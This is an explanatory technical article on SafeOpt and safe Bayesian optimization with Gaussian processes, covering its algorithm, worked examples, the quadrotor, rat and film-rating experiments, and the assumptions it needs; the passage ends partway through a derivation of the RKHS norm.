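# Safe exploration with Gaussian processes: how SafeOpt works, what it assumes and which texts teach it

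## What problem does safe exploration with Gaussian processes solve?

Safe exploration is learning by trial without letting any trial break a safety limit. The problem arises when people can judge a setting only by trying it, and a bad setting does damage during the trial. One family of methods handles this with Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a prediction and a margin of error for every untried setting. The best-known of these methods is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*.

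In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned two numbers in the software that steers a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, to a target position. One number multiplies the distance from the target, the other multiplies the velocity, and the sum of the two products sets the pitch angle. Each trial was a real five-second flight in which the quadrotor had to move one metre. With the starting pair, (−0.4, −0.4), it flew badly but stably. The algorithm could choose among 10,000 pairs, some of which were certain to cause a crash. The team could not calculate all the dangerous pairs in advance because the manufacturer's on-board controller was proprietary and they had no model of it.

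Medicine has the same problem with higher stakes. Doctors who treat a brain disorder with electrical stimulation must choose the strength, timing and place of the current, and the best choice differs from patient to patient. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) point out in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure. The safe limits also vary between patients, so there may be no fixed range that suits everybody.

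### The problem in symbols

Let D be the set of inputs (here the pairs of numbers) and let f be the unknown function that gives the performance f(x) of each input x. At trial t the algorithm picks an input x_t and receives a noisy measurement y_t = f(x_t) + ε_t. It should find an input with high performance in few trials. This is ordinary optimisation by experiment. Sui and colleagues added the condition that f(x_t) ≥ h at every trial, where h is a safety threshold.

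*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) defines safety separately for inputs and algorithms. An input is safe if its function value is at or above the threshold, and an algorithm is safe if it never queries an unsafe input during its run. Because the measurements are noisy, SafeOpt lets the user pick a small failure probability δ, and the whole run should stay safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

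The condition applies to the true value f(x_t), not the reading y_t. However, the tutorial and review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) applies the limit to the noisy measured value, so a setting whose true value is just inside the limit can still break it if noise pushes the reading past it.

A single threshold on performance is a crude way to express safety. It worked for the quadrotor because an unstable flight scores very badly, but a controller with high gains may follow its target closely on average and still overshoot. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore separates the performance f from the safety functions g_1, …, g_q, each of which must satisfy g_i(x) ≥ 0. For example, g_i(x) could be the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle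 during a run, minus the required margin.

This problem cannot be solved without prior knowledge, and the method requires two kinds. The first is a seed set, S_0, of inputs known to be safe before the first trial, since that trial could otherwise be unsafe. In robotics, a simulation or an engineer's experience can often supply a safe starting point, which need not perform well. The second is some regularity in f, so that a result at one input provides information about nearby inputs.

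The simplest regularity condition is a limit on slope. A function has Lipschitz constant L if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \, d(x, x')$$

for every two inputs, where d is the distance between them. Suppose that a noiseless trial at x returned 2, that the threshold is 0 and that L is 4. A move of 0.5 away from x can lower the value by 2 at most, so every input within 0.5 of x is safe, and nobody has to try those inputs to find out. With L = 40 the radius shrinks to 0.05.

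The user supplies both the threshold and the measured function, which limits what the approach can protect against. In the doctoral thesis *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Berkenkamp (2019) distinguishes two main sources of unsafe behaviour in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from rewards. In the first, the designers can measure safety but don't know the environment, so they can't tell beforehand which actions will do harm. In the second, they have specified the objective wrongly or don't know how to specify it, so the system would behave unsafely even with a perfect model of the environment. Berkenkamp addresses the first problem because it is more tractable, and SafeOpt addresses the same problem.

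A wrongly specified objective is still a problem, though. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on data from rats with spinal cord injuries, applying the safety threshold to the muscle activity that a stimulation pattern evokes. They wanted to avoid pain, among other harms, but a painful pattern would pass the threshold if it evoked strong muscle activity.

### Bayesian optimization and the Gaussian process

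Bayesian optimization searches for the best input to an unknown function that is expensive to evaluate. It fits a probabilistic model to the past trials, uses the model to choose the next trial, runs it, adds the result to the data and repeats. To choose a trial, it scores each candidate input with a formula called the acquisition function and picks the one with the highest score. These calculations take little effort compared with running a trial, such as a flight or a treatment session.

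The loop can be fast enough to run on a live animal. *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* describes an experiment in which a computer adjusted the strength of a brain stimulus while rats worked through a task. After each response, the computer added the reaction time to the data, refitted the model and set a new strength 3.5 seconds into the pause before the next trial. In all six rats, the procedure settled on a non-zero strength that shortened reaction times.

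The model in that experiment was a Gaussian process, the usual choice. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers that tuned real control and robotics hardware in this way, and only one used a different kind of model. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which any finite set of function values is jointly normal. A mean function and a kernel define it. Most authors set the mean function to zero. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function values at x and x′, which is how strongly they vary together. For the usual kernels, this covariance falls as the inputs move apart.

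How quickly the correlation falls depends on the lengthscale, the distance over which values stay correlated. For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues set it to 0.05 for both numbers because they judged that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 leads to very different performance. Their kernel is from the Matérn family and gives a correlation of about 0.48 between values at inputs 0.05 apart and about 0.14 at a distance of 0.1. With a longer lengthscale, each trial gives more information about distant inputs, so the search needs fewer trials, but the model is more likely to be too smooth for the real function. The kernel's settings and the noise variance are the model's hyperparameters.

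After t trials the model has an updated, or posterior, mean and variance at every input:

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y_t$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_t(x)$$

Here y_t is the list of measurements, k_t(x) lists the kernel values between x and the inputs already tried, K_t is the table of kernel values among those inputs, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of past measurements. The variance is its value before any data, k(x, x), minus the reduction due to the trials. The variance formula does not contain y_t, so with the hyperparameters fixed, the uncertainty at an input depends on where the trials took place and not on their results.

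A single trial is enough to see how this works. Let the kernel equal 1 at zero distance, let the noise variance be 0.01, and let the one measurement be 2. For an input whose correlation with the tried one is ρ, the formulas shrink to

$$\mu = \frac{2\rho}{1.01}, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1.01}.$$

At a nearby input with ρ = 0.8, the mean is about 1.58 and the standard deviation about 0.60. At a distant input with ρ = 0.1, they are about 0.20 and 0.99, almost the same as before the trial.

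This becomes a safety test with a confidence interval that extends a set number of standard deviations, called the scaling factor, to each side of the mean. With a factor of 2 and a threshold of 0, the interval at the near input runs from about 0.37 to 2.79. It lies entirely above the threshold, so the test certifies the input as safe. The interval at the distant input runs from about −1.79 to 2.19, so the test does not certify it. The distant input may well be safe, and perhaps better than the near one, but a single trial so far away cannot establish that. In this example, the test certifies inputs whose correlation with the tried input is about 0.71 or more. With the quadrotor's kernel, that corresponds to a step of roughly 0.03 in a square of settings 0.7 wide.

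A Lipschitz constant alone could also be used to infer that the neighbours of tried inputs are safe. The Gaussian process adds a way to handle noise and a finer description of smoothness. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, note that performance guarantees based on Lipschitz continuity alone get worse rapidly as the number of input dimensions grows, whereas guarantees for a very smooth kernel depend only weakly on that number.

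### Why the standard rule makes unsafe trials

Srinivas and colleagues analysed a simple rule for choosing the next trial, the Gaussian process upper confidence bound rule, or GP-UCB:

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in D} \; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\, \sigma_{t-1}(x)$$

The scaling factor here is the square root of a constant β_t; other papers, including the one on the quadrotor, write the factor itself as β. The rule picks the input whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. An input can score well because its predicted value is high or because the prediction is very uncertain. A rule based only on the predicted value would tend to get stuck on a minor peak, and one based only on the uncertainty would run trials in regions that cannot contain the maximum.

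Under the paper's assumptions, GP-UCB is guaranteed to have an average regret per trial that tends to zero as the number of trials grows. Regret is the gap between the best possible value and the value a trial obtains. The average can still tend to zero after a few terrible trials, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a crash on the first flight.

GP-UCB's rule does not use the lower end of the interval, which shows how bad the outcome might be. In the worked example, with a scaling factor of 2, the upper end is highest at a correlation of about 0.709, just below the 0.712 that the safety test requires. The rule's choice is nearly safe only because the first trial went well. If that trial had returned 0.5, the rule would have chosen an input with a correlation of about 0.24, where the lower end of the interval is about −1.8. The safety test would have certified only inputs with a correlation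 above 0.97. Seed sets usually give mediocre results, which lead GP-UCB away from the region where there is evidence of safety.

The quadrotor shows the same effect. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, a standard algorithm of this type would have tried the pair (0.1, 0.1) first, because the model was most uncertain there. That pair is the corner of the permitted square farthest from the starting pair, and it makes the vehicle unstable.

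Sui and colleagues also observed this behaviour in their experiments. On artificial functions drawn from a Gaussian process, where the model's assumptions held exactly, some of GP-UCB's trials fell below the threshold. They also tested film recommendation as a harmless substitute for a dangerous task, using the mean of all ratings as the threshold. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, GP-UCB proposed *Star Wars*, *Men in Black*, *A Close Shave* and then *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold.

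### Safe, constrained and cautious optimization

Safe Bayesian optimization is Bayesian optimization in which every trial must satisfy the constraints. Constrained Bayesian optimization also deals with unknown constraints but applies them only to the final answer. Stenger and colleagues illustrate the difference with overshoot, the distance by which a controlled system goes past its target. A constrained method must deliver a controller whose overshoot is below the limit, while a safe method must also keep the overshoot below the limit for every controller it tries.

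The usual constrained method fits another Gaussian process to the constraint, calculates each candidate's probability of satisfying it, and multiplies the expected improvement by that probability. A candidate with an expected improvement of 1 and a 60% chance of being feasible scores 0.60, while one with an expected improvement of 0.5 and a 99% chance scores about 0.50. The method therefore tries the first, despite its 40% chance of breaking the limit. This is sensible when a violation only wastes a simulation, but not when the experiment runs on a flying robot. Berkenkamp and colleagues distinguish their work from a constrained algorithm that Gelbart, Snoek and Adams published in 2014 because that algorithm may evaluate unsafe parameters.

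Some methods tolerate a degree of failure. A failure budget permits a fixed number of violations over the whole search. Methods for crash constraints handle trials that end early and return no usable measurement, for instance when an operator hits the stop button. A simple method records a fixed penalty for each crash, which steers later trials away from that region. It learns where crashes happen partly by causing them, so it suits equipment that survives a failed run.

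Cautious methods are harder to tell apart from safe ones, because they run the same kind of algorithm. They differ in the factor that scales the confidence intervals. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of a normal distribution at one input and one moment, but a safety guarantee needs the intervals to hold at all inputs and over all trials at once. Larger factors can achieve this under stated assumptions, but they are often too conservative to be practical. Most applications therefore fix the factor at 2 or 3. Stenger and colleagues note that this often invalidates the guarantee but may still give useful "cautious" behaviour. The quadrotor flights used a factor of 2, so by the strict definition they were cautious and not provably safe, although none of the 30 experiments fell below the threshold.

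## How does SafeOpt choose the next trial?

In each round, SafeOpt computes a confidence interval for every input, uses the intervals to work out which inputs are safe, and picks one of the safe inputs for the next trial. Stenger and colleagues wrote in 2026 that safe Bayesian optimization algorithms generally have this structure, and that SafeOpt's way of finding the safe set is still the most popular.

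A trial inside the safe set can help find the best of the inputs already certified as safe, or it can provide evidence for certifying more inputs. SafeOpt keeps a list of candidates for each purpose and tries the candidate whose value is most uncertain across both lists.

### The algorithm line by line

Sui and colleagues start from a finite set D of inputs, a kernel and noise level, a Lipschitz constant L, a seed set S_0 and a threshold h. Round t begins with the interval that the Gaussian process gives for each input after t − 1 trials:

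$$Q_t(x) = \left[\mu_{t-1}(x) - \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x),\;\; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\right]$$

In theory, the scaling factor √β_t is large enough for these intervals to contain f at every input and in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm then intersects the new interval with the earlier ones for the same input:

$$C_t(x) = C_{t-1}(x) \cap Q_t(x)$$

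C_t(x) has lower end ℓ_t(x), upper end u_t(x) and width w_t(x) = u_t(x) − ℓ_t(x). Before the first trial, C_0(x) runs from h to infinity for the seeds, because the user knows they are safe, and covers all real numbers for every other input.

Because of the intersection, lower bounds never fall and upper bounds never rise. Without it, a new measurement could lower an input's interval enough to remove that input from the safe set, and the convergence proof needs a safe set that never shrinks. The drawback is that if an interval ever misses the true value, no later measurement can bring that value back into C_t(x).

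The next line computes the safe set:

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \left\{ x' \in D : \ell_t(x) - L\, d(x, x') \ge h \right\}$$

This is the slope argument from the previous section, with the lower bound ℓ_t(x) in place of a noiseless measurement. Each certified input x therefore certifies every input within a radius of (ℓ_t(x) − h)/L. In the first round the lower bound at a seed is h, so the radius is zero and the first trial has to be at a seed. If a seed's true value equals the threshold, the radius stays zero and no number of trials there would certify a neighbour.

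Two subsets of S_t contain the candidates for the next trial. The potential maximizers are the certified inputs that could still turn out to be the best:

$$M_t = \left\{ x \in S_t : u_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} \ell_t(x') \right\}$$

If one certified input has a value of at least 5 and another has a value of at most 4, the algorithm rules out the second as the best input.

The expanders are the certified inputs at which a good result could enlarge the safe set. To find them, the algorithm counts the uncertified inputs that each certified input might add:

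$$g_t(x) = \left| \left\{ x' \in D \setminus S_t : u_t(x) - L\, d(x, x') \ge h \right\} \right|, \qquad G_t = \left\{ x \in S_t : g_t(x) > 0 \right\}$$

The condition is the same as for the safe set, except that it uses the upper bound instead of the lower one. An input x meets it if x would certify anything new when its value is as high as the interval allows. This optimism cannot cause an unsafe trial, since it only affects the choice among inputs that have already passed the test with the lower bound.

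Finally, the algorithm tries the most uncertain candidate:

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in M_t \cup G_t} w_t(x)$$

It adds the measurement to the data, updates the Gaussian process and begins the next round.

Berkenkamp and colleagues reject the simpler rule of trying the most uncertain input in the whole safe set, because it uses trials to learn the entire function, including at inputs that can neither be the best nor help expand the safe set. They also note that, with the usual kernels, the most uncertain inputs tend to lie on the edge of the safe set, so SafeOpt's early trials are almost all exploration. When the measurements come close to the safety limit, the algorithm begins to alternate between expanding the safe set and examining potential maximizers. The user doesn't have to set a weight between the two goals.

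The safe set can stay the same for several rounds while both candidate sets shrink. New candidates may appear when the safe set grows. The user can stop the search once no candidate's interval is wider than a chosen accuracy ε. The answer is then the certified input with the highest lower bound. With high probability, its value is within ε of the best value the algorithm could safely reach at that accuracy.

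### A run by hand

Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 0 to 5, with L = 1, a threshold of 0 and 2 as the only seed. The intervals below are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not come from a particular kernel.

In the first round, only the input 2 is certified, so the algorithm tries it. Suppose the interval there becomes [1.8, 2.2]. The inputs 1 and 3 are one step away, so their values are at least 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, and the algorithm certifies both. The inputs 0 and 4 are two steps away, where the guaranteed value is only 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, so the algorithm can't certify them yet.

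Suppose the Gaussian process gives the interval [0.4, 3.6] at input 3. The interval at input 1 is the same if the kernel depends only on distance. The best lower bound so far is 1.8, at input 2.

| Certified input | Interval | Width | Potential maximizer? | Inputs it might add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.4, 3.6] | 3.2 | yes, 3.6 ≥ 1.8 | 0, 4 |
| 2 | [1.8, 2.2] | 0.4 | yes, 2.2 ≥ 1.8 | 0, 4 |
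| 3 | [0.4, 3.6] | 3.2 | yes, 3.6 ≥ 1.8 | 0, 4, 5 |

Input 3 is a potential maximizer because its value could be as high as 3.6, twice the best value guaranteed so far. It is also an expander because a value of 3.6 there would guarantee at least 2.6 at input 4, 1.6 at input 5 and 0.6 at input 0. Inputs 1 and 3 tie for the greatest width. The algorithm could choose either, even though 3 might add more inputs to the safe set, because the rule only checks whether the count g_t is above zero. This example assumes it picks 3.

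The slope limit could have narrowed the interval at 3 before the trial. Since the value at 2 lies between 1.8 and 2.2, the value at 3 must lie between 0.8 and 3.2. SafeOpt uses L only to certify inputs and find expanders, not to tighten its intervals.

Suppose the trial at 3 gives [2.3, 2.7]. The value at input 4 is now guaranteed to be at least 1.3 and the value at input 5 at least 0.3, so the algorithm certifies both at once, without having tried 4. Input 0 remains uncertified. The lower bound at 3, three steps away, guarantees only −0.7 at input 0, and the lower bound at 2, two steps away, still guarantees only −0.2. Input 1 is next to input 0, but its lower bound of 0.4 guarantees only −0.6 there.

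The two candidate sets now differ. Input 2 is no longer a potential maximizer, because its upper bound of 2.2 is below the 2.3 guaranteed at input 3. It is still an expander, because a value of 2.2 would be just enough to certify input 0. Input 3 is a potential maximizer but not an expander, because even a value of 2.7 would not certify input 0 from three steps away. With a typical kernel, the next trial would be at input 5, the certified input farthest from any data.

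Whether the algorithm ever certifies 0 depends on the function. If the true value at 1 is 1.3, accurate measurements there will eventually raise the lower bound above 1, which is enough to certify 0. If the true values at 1 and 2 are 0.9 and 1.9, no number of trials will certify 0, even if the value there is comfortably positive. Sui and colleagues therefore judge the algorithm against the best input in the reachable set, rather than the best input overall. The reachable set contains the inputs that the algorithm could certify step by step from the seed set.

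### Why the highest upper bound is not enough

A simpler way to make GP-UCB safe is to keep its rule and restrict it to certified inputs. Sui and colleagues call this SAFE-UCB:

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in S_t} \; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\, \sigma_{t-1}(x)$$

SAFE-UCB is as safe as SafeOpt, because it uses the same safe set, but it can get stuck. Suppose the inputs 1 to 5 have true values 1.9, 1.2, 2.0, 2.8 and 3.5, again with L = 1 and a threshold of 0, and the algorithm has certified inputs 1 and 2, with the intervals [1.85, 1.95] and [0.7, 1.7]. SAFE-UCB picks input 1, which has the higher upper bound. Further trials there narrow the interval, but its upper end cannot fall below the true value of 1.9, so the algorithm keeps picking input 1. To certify input 3 from input 1, it would need a lower bound of 2 at input 1, which is impossible because the true value is lower. The search therefore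 stays at input 1 and never reaches the value of 3.5 at input 5.

SafeOpt doesn't get stuck, because it tries 2 even though 2 cannot be the best input. The upper bound at 2 is 1.7, so a trial there could show that 3 is safe, which makes 2 an expander. SafeOpt chooses 2 over 1 because its interval is ten times as wide. If the trial narrows that interval to [1.1, 1.3], 3 is certified as safe. Trials at 3 and 4 then let SafeOpt reach 5.

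The trap is permanent only if the scaling factor is fixed. In the theory, the factor grows with the number of trials, and this would eventually raise the upper bound at 2 above the one at 1, though perhaps only after a very long time. SafeOpt avoids the trap, but some of its trials extend the safe set without bringing the search closer to the maximum, because an input counts as an expander even when the inputs it might add look poor.

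It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Fiedler and colleagues returned to the upper-bound rule in 2024, partly because the sets M_t and G_t require a finite list of inputs, and a grid becomes unmanageable beyond about three dimensions. They applied the rule inside a safe set computed from a slope limit and a bound on the noise. On 100 artificial functions, with 1,000 runs on each, it performed only slightly worse than a version with expanders and potential maximizers. This was a mild test, though, because the functions all had a single input variable, and a connected safe region on a line can expand only at its two ends.

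### Certifying inputs without a Lipschitz constant

The original safe set makes little use of the Gaussian process. To certify x′, the algorithm looks at the lower bound of some other input x and subtracts the greatest possible drop. It ignores the model's own prediction at x′, even if that prediction is well above the threshold. Sui and colleagues therefore suggest a variant that accepts either kind of evidence:

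$$\max\left\{ \ell_t(x) - L\, d(x, x'),\; \ell_t(x') \right\} \ge h$$

This variant expands more aggressively and is less sensitive to the choice of L. Setting L to infinity turns off the slope test, so the variant certifies an input when its own lower bound is at or above the threshold, as in the worked example in the previous section.

Berkenkamp and colleagues adopted the rule for the quadrotor because L was one more number to tune. Setting it too low can lead to unsafe trials, and setting it too high makes the search more cautious than necessary. They also argue that the kernel already describes how smooth the function is, and that users find a kernel easier to specify than a Lipschitz constant. Fiedler and colleagues argue instead that a known limit on the slope is additional knowledge that the algorithm should use.

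The two tests can disagree in either direction. In the run by hand, suppose the Gaussian process gives an interval of ±1.6 around its prediction one step from a tried input and ±2.6 two steps away, and the prediction stays at 2.5 beyond input 3. After the trial at 3, the interval is [0.9, 4.1] at 4 and [−0.1, 5.1] at 5. The rule without L certifies 4 but not 5, which the slope test had accepted. With a longer lengthscale, the intervals would be narrower, and the rule without L could certify inputs farther away than the slope test does.

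Expanders also need a new definition, because if L is infinite, the original formula subtracts infinity from every upper bound and no input can qualify. To test a certified input x, Berkenkamp and colleagues suppose that a noiseless trial there returned the upper bound u_t(x). They recompute the Gaussian process with this imaginary data point and count the inputs that would newly pass the safety test. If there is at least one, x is an expander.

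Doing this for every certified input is slow because each imaginary point requires a new matrix inversion. SafeOpt selects only the most uncertain candidate, so the program first finds the widest interval among the potential maximizers. It then checks only the other certified inputs with wider intervals, starting with the widest, and stops at the first expander. It usually checks few inputs or none.

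On the quadrotor, this version went through three phases. The first few flights used settings close to the starting pair, until the model had established a small safe region. The next flights tried more widely spaced settings, which extended that region, and the last ones refined the best settings in smaller steps. Exploration can also help with the optimisation. In a one-dimensional illustration by Berkenkamp and colleagues, expanding the safe set revealed higher values, which ruled out all the earlier candidates for the maximum.

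Without L, Berkenkamp and colleagues show that every trial is still safe with the chosen probability if the confidence intervals contain the true values, but they say it is difficult to prove that the algorithm explores everything it can safely reach. They also use each round's intervals without intersecting them with earlier ones, so the safe set can shrink after a lower-than-expected measurement.

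The public Python library, also called SafeOpt, uses this version by default. Unless the user supplies a Lipschitz constant, it uses the Gaussian process intervals alone, with a scaling factor of 2, so the default algorithm differs from the one that Sui and colleagues analysed. Another option switches the selection rule to SAFE-UCB. According to the SafeOpt repository, the developers no longer actively maintain the package but still accept corrections and additions.

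### The original experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with SAFE-UCB and GP-UCB on simulated functions, film ratings and muscle responses recorded from rats. A computer supplied the results in every test, so SafeOpt never chose a stimulus for a live animal or a film for an actual viewer.

The simulation used 100 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, which produces very smooth functions. The inputs formed a 50 by 50 grid on a square. Each function had 100 randomly chosen safe points, each serving as the only seed of a separate run, so each safe algorithm had 10,000 runs of 100 trials. The slopes of several functions drawn from the same process gave an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Regret was the best value in the reachable set minus the best value found so far.

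SafeOpt had a lower average regret than SAFE-UCB, which in some runs failed to expand from poor inputs just above the threshold and settled on a local optimum. GP-UCB ended with negative regret because it could sample unsafe inputs and found values better than any in the reachable set. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB were "very unlikely" to go below the threshold, according to the paper, which gives no failure rate.

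The experiments probably did not test the proved guarantee, even though the model's assumptions held exactly. Fiedler and colleagues infer from the description that the experiments used some rule of thumb for the scaling factor instead of the value the theorem requires.

The second experiment used MovieLens-100k, a public data set with ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. Sui and colleagues set some users aside for testing and used the other users' ratings to compute 20 numbers for each film and 20 for each user. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products roughly reproduces the user's rating of the film. A test user's 20 numbers were unknown, so the team gave them a normal distribution fitted to the other users, which makes the test user's ratings a Gaussian process over films. An algorithm could recommend only films that the test user had rated, and it received the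 recorded rating. Each run lasted 300 iterations.

All three algorithms soon found a top-rated film, which is not hard when ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5. The more informative measure was how much of the reachable set each algorithm explored before its first unsafe recommendation. GP-UCB made one considerably sooner than the other two. When the runs continued despite violations, GP-UCB covered almost the whole reachable set, but its recommendations had a lower average rating and varied more. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB very rarely made unsafe recommendations, and SafeOpt reached slightly more films of the two.

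For the user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, SafeOpt began with *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, while SAFE-UCB chose *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Star Wars*, *Star Trek* and *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. The user had rated all of these above the threshold. Both algorithms stayed close to the seed, but SafeOpt moved a little further from it.

The third experiment used the recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. Four numbers described each stimulation pattern by giving the positions of the positive and negative electrodes, and the aim was to increase activity in the leg muscles. Sui and colleagues fitted a squared exponential kernel, with a separate lengthscale for each of the four numbers, to data from 351 stimulations covering 126 configurations.

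Over 300 iterations, the results were much like those for the films. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration, while the two safe algorithms, SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB, explored a large part of the reachable set. Their choices produced a clearly higher average response than GP-UCB's, with almost no difference between the two. Expanders therefore gave a clear advantage on the simulated functions but not in the rat data.

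In the rat experiment, the team could fit the kernel to hundreds of stimulations already recorded without SafeOpt's protection. A doctor with a new patient would have to choose the kernel, and with it the size of each safe step, before collecting comparable data from that patient.

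## What do the assumptions demand of the user?

SafeOpt guarantees that every trial stays safe with the chosen probability only if eight assumptions about the system are all true. The user has to settle them before the first trial. Fiedler and colleagues point out that when equipment must not fail, the user cannot choose a number by trying several values and keeping one that caused no accident. The evidence for the assumptions has to come from physics, simulation, past experience or trials already known to be safe.

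Two of the statements concern the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions that can be built from the user's kernel. Every function in it has a norm, which measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel, and the user must supply an upper limit B on that norm.

| Assumption | Meaning | Possible support | Can safe trials check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe seed | Every input in S_0 is at or above the threshold | Settings already in use, simulation, expert knowledge | Only by trying the seed, which does harm if the seed is unsafe |
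| Function in the RKHS | The kernel can build f with a finite norm | Knowledge of how smooth f is; automatic on a finite grid | In part: norms that keep growing on finer grids are a warning |
| Norm bound B | The norm of f is at most B | No general method | Trials can show that B is too small, never that it is large enough |
| Lipschitz constant L | f changes by at most L per unit of distance | Physics, sensitivity analysis, simulation | Trials can show that L is too small, never that it is large enough |
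| Noise with a known tail | Errors average zero, and large ones are rare to a known degree | Sensor data, repeated trials | Largely, by repeating a safe setting |
| Finite set of inputs | The algorithm chooses from a list | The user's own choice | No trial needed |
| Measurable safety | Every trial returns a number that reflects the harm | Knowledge of how the system fails | No: an overlooked harm appears only when it happens |
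| No change over time | Every trial measures the same f | Short experiments, maintenance records | In part, by repeating a safe setting |

### Seeds, noise and measurements

Sui and colleagues introduce the seed set as one that contains at least one safe input, but their theorem needs every seed to be safe. The algorithm needs this too, because its first trial can be at any of them. A user who is sure of one setting should therefore supply only that setting, without adding others that are probably safe. The algorithm initially sets the lower bound at each seed to h, so if measurements push the upper bound at an unsafe seed below h, the intersected interval becomes empty and reveals the error, but by then the unsafe trial has already taken place.

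Noise is easier, since the user can repeat a safe setting and look at the spread of the results. The precise condition has changed over the years. Sui and colleagues use normally distributed noise in their model, but their safety theorem assumes that no error ever exceeds a fixed size, which normal noise can do. Later proofs mostly assume sub-Gaussian noise, which for some known number R satisfies

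$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\nu \varepsilon}\right] \le e^{R^2 \nu^2 / 2} \quad \text{for every real } \nu.$$

The noise condition requires, roughly, that large errors be as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation R, or rarer. Bounded noise and normal noise both qualify. Fiedler and colleagues regard the condition as harmless in many cases, and its meaning is clear to a practitioner. But R has to cover everything that varies between repeated trials, not only sensor noise. In the quadrotor flights that Berkenkamp describes, the state measurements had little noise, and the noise setting mostly allowed for small differences in where each flight began.

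Some errors have heavier tails than sub-Gaussian noise. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) derives error bounds for two wider classes: sub-exponential noise, such as some errors in wind power forecasts, and noise for which the user knows only the variance. The noise term in the bound grows sharply when the user knows less. With a failure probability of 1%, a grid of 1,000 cells and a single step of the search, the formulas multiply it by about 5 for sub-Gaussian noise and by about 450 when only the variance is known. The paper also covers correlated errors. All these bounds still assume a known kernel and a known B.

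A safety measurement can also be precise but fail to reflect the danger. Berkenkamp tuned two settings of a second quadrotor controller, a time constant and a damping ratio, to reduce the tracking error over a five-second flight. At first, the only safety limit was on that same error. Very aggressive settings met the limit because they brought the vehicle to its target quickly, but they also amplified measurement noise, and the experiment ended in a serious crash. Berkenkamp then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the angular velocity, and the algorithm stopped expanding the safe set before it reached the dangerous settings. Changing the kernel or B would not have prevented the crash, because the tracking error did not measure the danger.

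A crashed run returns no usable number. The user can substitute a fixed penalty, but Stenger and colleagues warn that it may take considerable expertise to keep the function smooth at the border between failed and completed runs. An artificial jump there would conflict with the smoothness that the Gaussian process model assumes.

The function must also stay the same during the search, but motors wear, and a robot's performance may depend on its battery level. SafeOpt's lower bounds never fall, so a setting certified on the first day remains certified after the motor has worn. Repeating an old setting can reveal a change, but that trial is safe only if the change has been small. Stenger and colleagues describe two remedies: adding time to the kernel as an input, or deleting old data. The first requires prior knowledge of how the function changes over time. Without that knowledge, methods that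 detect a change and then delete old data show promise, but they rely more heavily on prior knowledge of how the function varies across inputs.

### What the RKHS norm measures

Fix one input x_i of a kernel and let the other vary. The result, k(·, x_i), is a function of one input, and for the usual kernels it looks like a bump centred on x_i. Adding up bumps with different centres and weights gives

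$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i), \qquad \|f\|_k^2 = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i, x_j).$$

The RKHS consists of all finite sums of this kind and their limits in the norm. A function has a large norm if it needs large weights, especially ones of opposite sign on neighbouring bumps, which let a sum of smooth bumps change sharply.

A function's RKHS norm depends on the kernel as well as the function. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists norms for several functions on the interval from −1 to 1 under three Matérn kernels of increasing smoothness. The sine wave sin(2πx) has norm 4.5 under the roughest kernel, 21.2 under the next and 64.7 under the smoothest. The V-shaped function |x| has norm 1.53 under the roughest kernel and infinite norm under the other two, because their spaces contain no function with a kink.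 A bound such as "the norm is below 10" is therefore meaningful only once the user has fixed the kernel and all its settings.

Two measurements are enough to see what data can reveal about the norm. Suppose that f is 0 at input a and 1 at input b, without noise, and that the kernel equals 1 at zero distance and ρ between a and b. Of all the functions that pass through both points, the one with the smallest norm uses just two bumps, centred on a and b. Their weights must satisfy

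$$\alpha_a + \rho\,\alpha_b = 0, \qquad \rho\,\alpha_a + \alpha_b = 1,$$

which gives α_b = 1/(1 − ρ²) and α_a = −ρ/(1 − ρ²). The norm is then

$$\|f\|_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

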